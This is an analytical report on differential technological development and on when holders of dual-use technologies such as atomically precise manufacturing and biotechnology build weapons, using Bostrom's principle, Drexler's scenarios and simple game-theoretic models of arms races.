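# Differential technological development and the timing of weapons from dual-use technologies

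## The idea of steering the order of technologies, and the terms it needs

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which they arrive. Its supporters want dangerous technologies to come later and beneficial ones sooner, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002). In recent years it has drawn particular interest from people who worry about synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

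The strategy is hard to apply to technologies that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Work on viruses can lead to vaccines or biological weapons, and enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. The state, firm or group that controls a working version of such a technology (the "holder") decides what to make with it, and the medicine may come years before or after the weapon. If the medicine comes first, defences may be ready by the time anyone needs them, but if the weapon comes first, people live for a while with a danger they cannot defend against. Whether holders tend to put the beneficial use first of their own accord is a factual question, separate from whether anyone else can push them to do so.

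### Two meanings of "dual-use"

A technology of this kind is usually called "dual-use", a term with two meanings. *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) dates the split to 2001. Before then, people used the term mostly in export control, for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Then Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected. After that, biologists and their regulators began to use "dual-use" for research that could be used for good or harm.

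The two meanings differ on a drug that treats post-traumatic stress disorder in soldiers, which has a military use, but a good one. They also differ on a smallpox virus altered in the way the mousepox virus was. Its malign use is obvious, but it would be a poor weapon for an army because nobody can control a highly lethal pathogen after its release, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult.

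Whether a soldier or a civilian holds a weapon matters little for questions about timing, so this report defines a dual-use technology as one with both beneficial and weapons applications. Under this definition, medicine for soldiers is a beneficial application and a cult's virus is a weapons application.

### What Bostrom proposed

Bostrom argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to keep everyone from developing it in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can work despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines that could survive in the wild might be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. So he recommended slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies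 and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that public opposition, without an outright legal ban, stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to pursue. If he is right, "commercial potential" depends partly on politics, and even an imperfect ban is a useful way to change the order in which technologies are developed.

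In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom restated the idea as a principle with two parts. The first is "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second is to speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risk from nature or from other technologies. He added that the principle also applies to disasters that would devastate civilisation without ending it.

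Bostrom wrote of slowing "implementation" in 2002 and "development" in 2019. The earlier wording better fits a dual-use technology such as uranium enrichment. A state that enriches uranium for its reactors has already developed most of what a bomb programme needs, but it can still choose which use to implement.

Both versions lean on the notion of a protective technology: one that lowers the probability or the harm of a catastrophe caused by another technology or by nature. Bostrom's examples from biology are vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and in 2019 he added better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. (Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies belong on such a list.)

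How much a protective technology helps depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. The mousepox virus is a discouraging example, since it killed half of the vaccinated mice too. Bostrom thought a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it and gains an advantage over its potential enemies. He also conceded that changing the order of technologies cannot by itself fix a lasting vulnerability, where protection is far harder to build than the weapon or where attackers keep the advantage even once technology is fully mature.

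### Narrower than a halt, and part of something wider

Steering the order of technologies is different from slowing technology in general. Bostrom wrote that stopping technological development altogether would require the world to cease almost all inventive activity. He thought that was unrealistic, and that if it did happen, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Holding back selected technologies means giving up less. His example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could let people make bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. A slightly lower price for nuclear electricity would hardly make up for that.

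A uniform slowdown would also leave the order unchanged. If all research ran at half its present speed, the weapon and the defence against it would both arrive later, and the time between them would double.

The strategy is compatible even with a strong form of technological determinism, in which people will sooner or later build everything they can build. They could still affect when each technology arrives, and Bostrom gave several reasons why the timing matters. Protection might arrive before the weapon it defends against. If it arrives later, the gap might still be short enough for other countermeasures, or luck, to get the world through it. And if civilisation is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, a dangerous invention will do less harm if it arrives later.

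Other writers have extended the idea beyond technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means putting intellectual work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. The term covers philosophy as well as engineering, because they wanted people to solve open problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone built a very powerful AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group, uses "differential progress" for a still broader category that includes any lasting change that raises or lowers risk. The spread of democracy might be one such change, but it is awkward to call it an intellectual advance, let alone a technological one, because few countries would need to invent anything to adopt it. Bostrom listed peace and international cooperation as worthy goals but put them outside differential technological development.

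Convergence Analysis also notes that reducing risk does not always do good, a point that applies to the narrow idea as much as to the wide one. Slowing a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive counts as differential progress, but it may well be a mistake.

### The early test case: atomically precise manufacturing

Nanotechnology was Bostrom's main example in 2002, and much of the early debate used it too. The kind at issue is atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for building large objects from molecular parts placed with atomic precision. Eric Drexler popularised an early version in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which tiny machines called assemblers bond atoms into chosen patterns. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving,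 describes his later version, a factory that might fit on a desk. It would take in molecules made of common elements such as carbon and silicon, move them into place mechanically and assemble whatever object a data file specifies. Computers, materials, medicine and weapons would probably become far cheaper and better. For weapons, the reviewers guessed at new kinds of drones and at easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium. The factories could also make more factories. In *Nanosystems*, a technical book of 1992, Drexler proposed production systems that could double in number in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. At that pace, given enough power and raw material, one factory becomes about 400 in a day and about 160,000 in two days. A small group could arm itself without an industrial base. A state slightly ahead of its rivals could build an arsenal before they caught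 up, and Drexler thought that a lag of a single day could be fatal.

Nobody has settled whether such factories are possible. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined the question in 2006 and reached no conclusion. It found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not think anyone could use them to predict reliably what such systems would eventually do, and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive in 2004, reporting no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy doubted that this verdict applied to the factories, because the Royal Society seemed to have in mind the looser 1986 idea of assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked Drexler's proposals in a published exchange of letters that none of Open Philanthropy's interviewees called conclusive. The physicist Richard Jones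 doubted that engineers could get from soft, biological components to the hard, dry machinery Drexler wants, but he could not rule it out. Open Philanthropy's own brief review rests mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle but disagreed about how far away it was. As of 2015, Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

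The example is still a useful illustration because it is such a pure case of dual use. The machine that makes the medicine can also quickly make the weapon.

### Drexler's version: the defence cannot come first

*Engines of Creation* contained most of Bostrom's idea sixteen years before he named it. Drexler rejected attempts to suppress research, whether by local law, treaty or conquest, but thought "selective, intelligently targeted delay" could help hold threats back until people were ready for them. He was less hopeful about what "ready" could mean than a slogan like "defences first" suggests.

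Drexler's worst case was a dangerous replicator, a machine that copies itself in the open and outcompetes living things. (He has since said that this could not happen by accident and that somebody would have to design such a machine.) The defence he proposed was an "active shield", a population of small machines that would hunt replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. But engineers would need assemblers to build the shield, and assemblers would already make dangerous replicators possible. The replicator is also easier to design than the shield, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Drexler concluded that even vigorous and foresighted preparation would probably not prevent "a time of danger".

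Most of his practical advice is about getting through that time. The "leading force", his name for whoever develops assemblers first, should keep replicators behind walls or in space. It should give the public limited assemblers, which make only the products programmed into them and so could not make nuclear weapons unless someone had programmed them to. Scientists who need more freedom would work in sealed laboratories, smaller than a thumb, that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Cheap goods and safe laboratories would give other groups less reason to develop their own assemblers, and the leading force could hide the records of how it made the first ones. Drexler called these delaying tactics. He expected other groups to develop assemblers independently in the end, and hoped the shield would be working by then.

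In this plan the holder offers the beneficial uses early and withholds the weapons from everyone else, but does not give up weapons itself. Drexler expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and thought it would probably use its strength to keep opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt. Bostrom's preferred sequence for nanotechnology is similar. He wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers", which would allow one or two powers to have those capabilities earlier.

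### Four dates and three intervals

Saying that a weapon "arrives" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that researchers have shown the principle is sound, that a weapon works, that armed forces have deployed it in numbers, or that it has spread to many actors. The dates of these stages can be decades apart, or perhaps only days apart with factories that double in three hours. Two other dates matter for the order of uses: when the underlying technology first becomes usable for anything, and when an adequate defence is in place. Here is an invented technology with all six dates.

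| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Researchers demonstrate the principle |
| 4 | A holder has a usable version of the technology |
| 9 | A weapon made with it works |
| 11 | Armed forces deploy the weapon |
| 16 | An adequate defence is in place |
| 20 | The weapon spreads to many actors |

The weapons delay is the time between a technology becoming usable and the first usable weapon made with it. In the table it lasts five years, from year 4 to year 9. The exposure gap is the time between the first working weapon and an adequate defence, which in the table is seven years, from year 9 to year 16. It starts with the first working weapon because a desperate holder might use a prototype. Bostrom's 2002 condition for nanotechnology is more lenient, requiring only that the defence be in place before the weapon spreads. The defence in the table meets this condition by four years, although the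 world has spent seven years exposed to whoever had the weapon first.

Whether a shield is adequate also depends on the attacker. Drexler thought a shield could cope with a few loose replicators, or with whatever a group could assemble in secret. He made no such prediction about an open-ended arms race between two great powers with assemblers.

Latency is the ability to build a weapon at short notice without having built it. A holder can be latent only during the weapons delay, but may not be latent for all of it. If the engineers in the table need until year 8 to work out how to make the weapon, the holder is latent for one year, and the other four years of delay come from inability. Delay that comes from latency is less reliable, because a latent holder that becomes alarmed can end it within months, whereas a government that still faces technical difficulties can't remove them by changing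 its mind.

Drexler's problem looks a little less bleak than he made it sound. He argued that the defence must come after the weapon has become possible, but the exposure gap opens only when somebody has built the weapon. If neither the holder in the table nor anybody else built it until year 16, the weapons delay would be twelve years and the exposure gap would be zero, even though the defence needed the same technology as the weapon.

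That result assumes that people work on the defence before the weapon exists. If they start only when the weapon appears in year 16, and need seven years, the defence arrives in year 23 and the gap is as long as it was before.

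## Why a holder might develop beneficial uses before weapons

Even without a treaty or outside pressure, some holders might go years without building a weapon because they would rather make something else first. The argument for expecting this has five premises.

1. The holder's capacity is scarce, so it has to choose what to make first.
2. Beneficial uses return more than weapons for each unit of capacity.
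3. No serious threat is near.
4. If a threat did appear, the holder could still build the weapon in time.
5. Nobody else builds the weapon first.

When all five are true, the holder has a selfish reason to postpone the weapon. The argument's main attraction is that it would apply to a ruthless government as well as a kind one. But it supports only delay, since the holder may still build the weapon as soon as it has finished the more rewarding work.

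### One team and two projects

Suppose the holder has no rival and has a single team that can complete one project a year. Once finished, a civilian project would yield 10 units of value to the holder each year, and a weapon would yield 4. For a state, the weapon's value might consist of prestige and bargaining power. The holder wants both projects, so it only has to decide which to do first.

| Year | Yield if the civilian project goes first | Yield if the weapon goes first |
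| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 and every later year | 14 | 14 |

The holder loses a year of output, worth 10, if it develops the civilian project second, and loses 4 if it develops the weapon second. It therefore develops the civilian project first and ends up 6 better off.

This delays the weapon by only a year. If the team had ten civilian projects, each worth more than 4 a year, the delay would be ten years. If this argument is right, the delay grows with the number of valuable civilian uses a technology has.

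The comparison also depends on how long each project takes. Say the civilian project needs three years and the weapon still needs one. Doing the weapon first loses one year of civilian output, or 10, while doing the civilian project first loses three years of the weapon, or 12. The holder would therefore do the weapon first, even though it is worth less than half as much once finished. This could easily happen with a medicine that has to go through years of safety trials.

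The two projects may also share much of their work. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 remark that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. If half the work is common to both projects, whichever comes second takes only six more months. The holder then loses 5 by putting the civilian project second and 2 by putting the weapon second, so the advantage of doing the civilian project first shrinks from 6 to 3. The holder also becomes latent as a by-product of its civilian work, which makes it safer to postpone the weapon.

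Even where the argument works, it implies only that the holder will develop the most rewarding use first, and that may not be a protective one. Protection often benefits people who never paid for it, as when a vaccine slows an epidemic, so the holder collects only part of its value. A firm that spends ten years on better batteries and cheaper cosmetics delays the weapon by ten years but may be no closer to a defence.

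The two premises about threats are harder to quantify. The civilian project has an advantage of 6 in the original example, so developing it first is still better only if the holder expects to lose less than 6 by going without the weapon for the extra year. A government with a hostile neighbour might expect to lose far more, especially if the neighbour is working on the same weapon.

Whether the holder could still arm in time depends partly on how much warning it gets. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a government might develop atomically precise manufacturing in secret in as little as ten years. He pointed out that the project would not necessarily need leading physicists and chemists, so observers might not be able to detect it by noticing that such people had stopped publishing.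 The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought dangerous advances were very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless they came from a secret programme of this kind. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

### Factories that copy themselves

The argument no longer holds if capacity is abundant. With two teams, the holder in the example could finish both projects by the end of the first year. A holder with enough capacity for both would have no reason to delay the weapon unless it saw no net benefit in building it.

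Atomically precise manufacturing would be the extreme case, because its factories could make more factories. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler gave an even shorter copying time than in *Nanosystems*. A device that moves molecular parts at 10 centimetres a second, spaced a nanometre apart, can perform about 100 million reactions a second. Drexler cut this rate a hundredfold to allow for the rest of the machinery, and estimated that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, given enough energy and cooling.

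Even if a factory took a day to copy itself, as in one of Phoenix's examples, the holder could have a second one the next day. The holder would lose about 0.01 by delaying the weapon for a day and about 0.03 by delaying the civilian project instead. That difference is too small to base a national strategy on.

Some things, such as energy and good designers' time, would still be scarce. Phoenix expected the factories to make design easier too, because engineers could make and test parts on the spot. He also described a "design-ahead" approach, in which a government draws up designs before it has factories that can make them. In that case the order of uses might depend on which designs were ready when the first factory started. A country with finished weapon designs and only vague plans for medicine would get the weapons first, even if it valued the medicine much more.

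All this remains hypothetical. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as still in its early stages, with applications mostly in specialised areas.

### Drexler on abundance and conflict

Drexler thinks abundance would also reduce the desire for weapons. In the same interview he said that atomically precise manufacturing could reduce at least some of the major pressures expected to drive conflict this century, particularly over resources, climate and economic development. A government that planned to use the technology to win those conflicts would be preparing for conflicts that the technology was about to make obsolete. He thought this mistake could produce incoherent and needlessly risky policies, and that governments would have to rethink their national interests. For the same reason, he wanted early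 discussion to start with problems such as energy, clean water and medicine, where every country could gain, and not to be dominated by arms control.

He took the idea further in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk about what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. His 2024 essay of the same title applies the idea to AI and argues that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce the incentive to fight, even when a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other.

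Some invented numbers illustrate how that could be true. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to a country, so each extra dollar matters less as the country gets richer. If two equal countries each become a thousand times richer, each gains three of these steps. If one then seized the other's wealth, it would double its own, which is worth only another 0.3 of a step. Fighting for that would make sense only if the risk of losing the whole increase were below about 9 percent.

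The usual objection is that countries fight over more than resources. Drexler concedes this, though he considers competition for resources a powerful cause of conflict. A government that is a thousand times richer can still fear its neighbour, and may fear it more than before if the neighbour's factories can produce an arsenal in a week. Drexler's argument also depends on people understanding the prospects in advance, which is a demanding condition for a technology whose feasibility is still disputed. Governments that don't believe in the abundance until it arrives will meanwhile keep planning for the old conflicts.

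Economic theory gives some support to the idea that a holder would develop beneficial uses first. Clancy summarises growth models by the economists Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which people benefit less from extra consumption as they become richer, and so give up more growth to improve their chances of survival. A rich society might therefore put protective technologies first, although a frightened government may well count weapons as spending on survival.

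While manufacturing capacity is scarce, a government can badly want a weapon and still put it off because it wants other things more. Once factories can make everything at once, even a weak desire for the weapon is enough for the government to build it. For Drexler's argument to hold, abundance would have to reduce that desire almost to zero in every government that has the technology.

### Markets, rivals and reputation

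Firms have reason to put civilian uses first because civilians are often better customers. Chapman (2022), in *Reliance on Dual-Use Technology Is a Trap*, complains that the US Department of Defense buys so slowly that it is more likely to put a young company out of business than to help it grow. Officials and investors therefore advise start-ups to succeed in the commercial market before they approach the military. A firm with software for steering drone swarms might spend years looking for buyers in entertainment or utilities, even if it really wanted to sell to the military. Chapman estimates that the armed forces end up with technology that is at best five to ten years old.

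He gives no data for that estimate, and as the manager of an investment firm specialising in national security, he has an interest in faster and larger defence contracts. The incentive he describes is plausible, but it applies to only part of the arms industry, since large contractors design munitions, fighters and warships for the military from the start. It also depends on purchasing rules that a government can change. Chapman claims that China, which coordinates its industry and military closely, acquires new defence capabilities five to six times faster than the United States. A lag of five to ten years also makes it harder to believe that a holder could build the weapon in time to meet a threat.

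A government may hold off on developing weapons because a visible weapons programme gives rivals a reason to start their own. Restraint can prevent this only if rivals can see it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Tristan Volpe finds that biotechnology is thoroughly mixed into the civilian economy and that its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. He calls this combination a "dead zone" for verifiable cooperation. Rivals may therefore still suspect a government that makes only vaccines, even though it has given up whatever the weapon was worth to it.

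Concern for reputation has a similar weakness as a reason to delay weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited these weapons since 1975, and Michelle Bentley argues in the same collection that policymakers have neglected the real revulsion people feel towards them. But the convention has no system for monitoring or enforcement, so a government that cares only about its reputation can protect it by developing the weapons in secret.

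### Weapons that nobody wants

A holder might also leave a weapon unbuilt because it would be useless. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue this about the worst engineered pathogens in their essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A highly contagious and lethal virus would probably spread back to the country that released it, so no government that cares about its citizens, or even just its leaders, could sensibly use it. Other governments know this, so they would not believe a threat to use it, and the virus would not work as a deterrent. Governments would also have no need to match a rival's stockpile, and keeping one would risk an accident or theft.

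The argument applies only to pathogens that spread easily. Anthrax hardly passes between people, so an army could use it without infecting its own country. Curran and Eyal also discuss governments that might expect to escape the worst of a pandemic, such as a rich country with good hospitals or an island that can close its ports. The most troubling case is a government that secretly vaccinates its whole population. If the vaccine prevented 97 percent of deaths, they reckon that the attack could still kill 3 percent of the government's own people, which would usually be too many. A government facing genocide might accept that many deaths, and a better vaccine would reduce them. They conclude that sufficiently effective vaccines are themselves dual-use.

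The effect of a protective technology on a weapon's usefulness depends on who receives the protection as well as when it arrives. A vaccine that everyone has makes a biological weapon less useful, but it can make the weapon more useful if only the holder has it. This complicates the case for developing protective technologies first.

In his GiveWell interview, Phoenix said that the threats from nanotechnology might never materialise, because biotechnology has many potentially dangerous uses that nobody has pursued. His other example was gasoline, which might once have sounded frightening, though its use for starting fires turned out not to be a major threat.

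The record on biological weapons is less comforting than Phoenix suggests. In the introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a review by W. Seth Carus of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing such weapons since 1915. Carus concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives Phoenix some support, but they had still pursued the dangerous use.

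People may have left some harmful uses alone because they found them too difficult. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to making bioweapons was the difficulty of the research, more than access to materials. If so, restraint may fade as the work gets easier, and Clancy expects AI to make some of it much easier. The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If the chance of a disaster were 1 percent a year, there would be a 60 percent chance of seeing none in fifty years.

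The comparison with gasoline understates the harm that a single exception to the general restraint could do. Armies turned gasoline into napalm, but each litre burns only once, while a pathogen or a self-copying factory can multiply. Phoenix himself did not rely on his hope. He thought weapons from these factories would be much easier to use than to defend against, and he worried about arms races and pre-emptive attacks.

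### Firms, leading states and small groups

The five premises fit some holders much better than others.

| Premise | Firm | State with a long lead | Small group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity is scarce | Yes | Often not, as it can pay for both uses | Yes, severely |
| Beneficial uses return more | Usually, if civilians are the main buyers | Depends on how much it values military power | Depends on what the group wants |
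| No serious threat is near | The firm may not care, unless its government does | True while the lead lasts | Varies |
| It could build the weapon in time | Only with a government behind it | Probably | Doubtful |
| Nobody else builds it first | Matters mainly if it loses sales | True while the lead lasts | Often false |

The argument applies best to a firm, though a firm can't always decide for itself. If its government offers enough money or invokes the national interest, the firm may develop the weapon first.

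A large state can probably afford to develop weapons and beneficial uses at the same time. Clancy notes that at its peak the atomic bomb project used about 0.1% of American workers and 0.2% of the country's economic output. But the project competed for a much smaller pool of physicists and engineers, so even a state with plenty of money may have to choose which uses its specialists work on. If specialists aren't scarce, a leading state that delays weapons probably does so because it feels safe, and that reason weakens as its lead shrinks.

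Small groups have the least capacity, so they have the strongest reason to choose carefully what to develop. A small group that wants to make useful things will use its limited capacity for those rather than for weapons. But a group that wants to kill people does not value a medicine above a weapon, so limited capacity gives it no reason to develop the medicine first.

Phoenix once preferred a government project, but by 2014 he thought it would be safer for a loose community of hobbyists and academics to develop atomically precise manufacturing in public. Their work would have no military component and would advance gradually, giving society time to adjust, and any one country would be less likely to gain a decisive lead. He thought that with a well-designed start such a community might build objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, but a self-copying factory would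 need more money and coordination than it could soon muster. His preference therefore relies on the community lacking those resources, at least for a while.

### Clancy on large and small organisations

Clancy is less worried about large organisations than Phoenix is. New technologies are usually expensive at first and then become cheaper, so governments and big companies get them years before small groups do. Only states have ever built nuclear weapons, for example. Clancy adds that most people do not want to hurt others, so groups that do will tend to be small. These groups also have to recruit in secret, whereas a company working on vaccines can advertise for staff, raise money openly and ask outside experts for advice. Large organisations could therefore use a new technology for defence before small groups can misuse it.

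He turns this into a simple model. Each year the stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction *g*. Large organisations can use new capabilities at once, and everyone else has to wait *T* years. A share *s* of the capabilities is protective and a share *o* is offensive. If only small groups attack, the ratio of protective capabilities available to large organisations to offensive capabilities available to small ones is

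*s*(1 + *g*)^*T* / *o*.

Suppose the two shares are equal and small groups lag by 20 years. With growth of 3 percent a year, large organisations have 1.8 protective capabilities for every offensive one that small groups can use, and with growth of 4 percent they have 2.2. Faster science improves the ratio because a 20-year lag then puts small groups further behind. This is an argument against slowing all science. Clancy left the effect out of the main part of his study because he thought it was probably small.

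The result depends on the lag staying the same. At 4 percent growth, cutting the lag to ten years reduces the ratio from 2.2 to 1.5. Clancy also considers that AI might give small groups some of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. If they got half of those capabilities immediately, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make a similar argument about AI. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Savings like these let more people build a system of a given quality, but they also let the biggest spenders build a better one. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the systems of large developers. Those developers could use their lead to build defences, for instance by finding security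 flaws in software before weaker systems can exploit them. They lose the lead if they publish their models, and it shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in some fields, possibly including biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a better system cannot protect people.

That warning also applies to Clancy's model, because he counts capabilities without asking whether the protective ones work against the dangerous ones. A hundred protective technologies would help little if none of them worked against the virus that somebody released. His argument also requires the organisations with the lead to use it for defence. Clancy cites the response to COVID-19 as evidence that they would. Roughly one in every 20 to 25 scientific papers published in 2020 concerned the disease. But that work began after the virus was spreading. A better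 precedent for his argument is the rise in funding for the main US infectious disease institute in the 2000s, which he attributes to the anticipation of bioterrorism.

The model's most important assumption is that only small groups attack, although Clancy's summary of his study refers to both "state and non-state actors" engineering viruses. A hostile state would get new capabilities as early as the defenders do, so the waiting time *T* would be zero and the ratio would be *s*/*o*, however fast science grew. The 23 countries that had or probably had biological weapons programmes were all large organisations in Clancy's sense, so his argument does not apply to attacks by governments like theirs.

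## What leads holders to build weapons early

Even a small fear of a rival can lead a holder to build the weapon first when it has a better use for its capacity. In the earlier example of a holder with one team, the civilian project would yield 10 a year and the weapon 4, so with no rival the holder gained 6 by doing the civilian project first. If there is a rival, it may build the same weapon within the year, with probability *p*, and the holder would then lose 100 if it had no weapon of its own.

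The expected loss from postponing the weapon is now 4 + 100*p*, where 4 is the lost yield and 100*p* is the expected loss from meeting the rival unarmed, while the loss from postponing the civilian project is still 10.

| Chance that the rival arms | Cost of postponing the weapon | Cost of postponing the civilian project | What the holder does first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | 10 | Civilian project |
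| 3% | 7 | 10 | Civilian project |
| 6% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 10% | 14 | 10 | Weapon |
| 50% | 54 | 10 | Weapon |

Once *p* exceeds 6 percent, the holder does better to build the weapon first. Even a holder that is 90 percent sure its rival will do nothing should do so, although the civilian project is worth two and a half times as much. If *p* is 50 percent, the civilian project would have to yield more than 54 a year to justify delaying the weapon.

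The threshold probability is the difference between the two yields divided by the loss, so it falls as the loss grows. If the loss from meeting the rival unarmed were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.6 percent. An intelligence service probably could not assure a government that the risk was that low.

Good warning makes waiting much safer. If the holder had an 80 percent chance of noticing the rival's programme and finishing its own weapon in time, the expected loss would fall to 20*p* and the threshold would rise to 30 percent. The threshold also rises if the weapon would protect the holder poorly. A weapon that prevented half the loss would be worth building early only if *p* exceeded 12 percent, and one that prevented none of it would not counter the threat.

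A holder below the threshold may still see its rival arm first. Suppose the holder has ten civilian projects to finish, one a year, and the rival has a 5 percent chance of arming each year. Postponing the weapon is the better choice every year, but there is a 40 percent chance that the rival arms at some point in the ten years.

### The security dilemma

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on what the holder does, because the rival is making the same calculation. The rival's own *p* is the chance that the holder arms. If the holder builds a weapon out of caution, the rival has more to fear and is more likely to build one too, which seems to confirm the holder's fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. One country's attempt to make itself safer makes others feel less safe, and their response leaves everyone worse off. It arises because weapons bought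 for defence usually look much like weapons bought for attack.

In the example, arming first leaves the holder a net 6 worse off than if both sides wait. This figure includes the weapon's own yield.

| | Rival waits | Rival arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder waits | 0 | −100 |
| Holder arms | −6 | −6 |

If the rival ranks the outcomes the same way, both sides do best when neither arms, but each would rather arm than be the only one without a weapon. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both sides wait or both arm. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would arm whatever the other did.

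The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that rational governments can end up in an arms race even when both would rather wait, if neither can be quite sure what the other wants. If both knew that they both preferred to wait, they would have no obvious reason to race. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who analysed the security dilemma as a stag hunt in 1978, had thought that irrationality drove the resulting arms races.

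### How a small doubt becomes an arms race

In their model, two governments decide at the same moment, and only once, whether to build a new weapon. Three quantities determine the results.

- *c* is what it costs a government to arm. It can include money, moral reluctance and other goals that the government has to give up.
- *d* is the loss a government suffers if it is unarmed and the other side arms.
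- *μ* is the gain from being the only one with the weapon.

Both governments know *d* and *μ*, but each knows only its own *c*. Each also knows how costs are distributed among governments, and the two costs are independent. The loss *d* is larger than any possible *c*, so every government would arm if it were certain that the other was arming. A government whose *c* is below *μ* would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström assume that *μ* is small, so such governments are rare.

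A government that puts the chance of the other side arming at *p* will arm if

*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

The holder in the earlier example is one such government, with a *c* of 6 and a *d* of 100. If *μ* is negligible, the formula gives the same 6 percent threshold as before.

Now suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 50, *d* is 100 and *μ* is 0.5. Only 1 percent of governments are committed armers. But every government knows that the other side has at least a 1 percent chance of arming, so governments with a cost below 1.5 arm too. Including the committed armers, 3 percent of governments now arm. Every government therefore faces at least a 3 percent chance that the other side will arm, and the same reasoning repeats.

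| Chance that the other side arms | Governments that arm in response | Share of all governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (any) | Cost below 0.5 | 1% |
| 1% | Cost below 1.5 | 3% |
| 3% | Cost below 3.5 | 7% |
| 7% | Cost below 7.4 | 15% |
| 15% | Cost below 15.3 | 31% |
| 31% | Cost below 30.9 | 62% |
| 62% | All | 100% |

The governments reason through these steps before any of them builds a weapon. The holder with a cost of 6 joins in the fourth row. It arms because it expects slightly less reluctant governments to arm, which they would do only out of fear of others. It does not think its rival is aggressive, and may be almost certain that the rival would prefer to wait. With costs spread in this way, everybody arms in the only equilibrium, even if only one government in a million is a committed armer.

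The chain doesn't always run to the end. Baliga and Sjöström found the exact condition for it to do so when committed armers are very rare. If *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, a race is certain when

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

In other words, at every level of reluctance there must be enough less reluctant governments to frighten those at that level into arming. An even spread of costs meets this condition. But suppose that 1 percent of governments are committed armers and all the others have costs between 20 and 50. A 1 percent risk would lead only governments with costs below 1.5 to arm, and none of the others has a cost that low. They can all wait, although they would still arm if they came to expect a race.

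Valuable civilian uses make a government more reluctant to arm first, because it has more to lose by doing so. In this model, though, its own reluctance may not keep it out of a race. If it stood to lose 40 by arming first, it would still arm once it expected 62 percent of governments to do so. Civilian uses prevent the race only if nearly every government values them highly and knows that the others do too.

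Early arming also requires each side to be uncertain about the other. If everyone knew that the holder would lose 6 by arming, the rival would have no reason to fear it, and the holder would only have to worry about the 1 percent chance that the rival was a committed armer, so both could wait. A holder therefore makes itself safer by proving how much it would lose by arming, because the rival then has less reason to arm.

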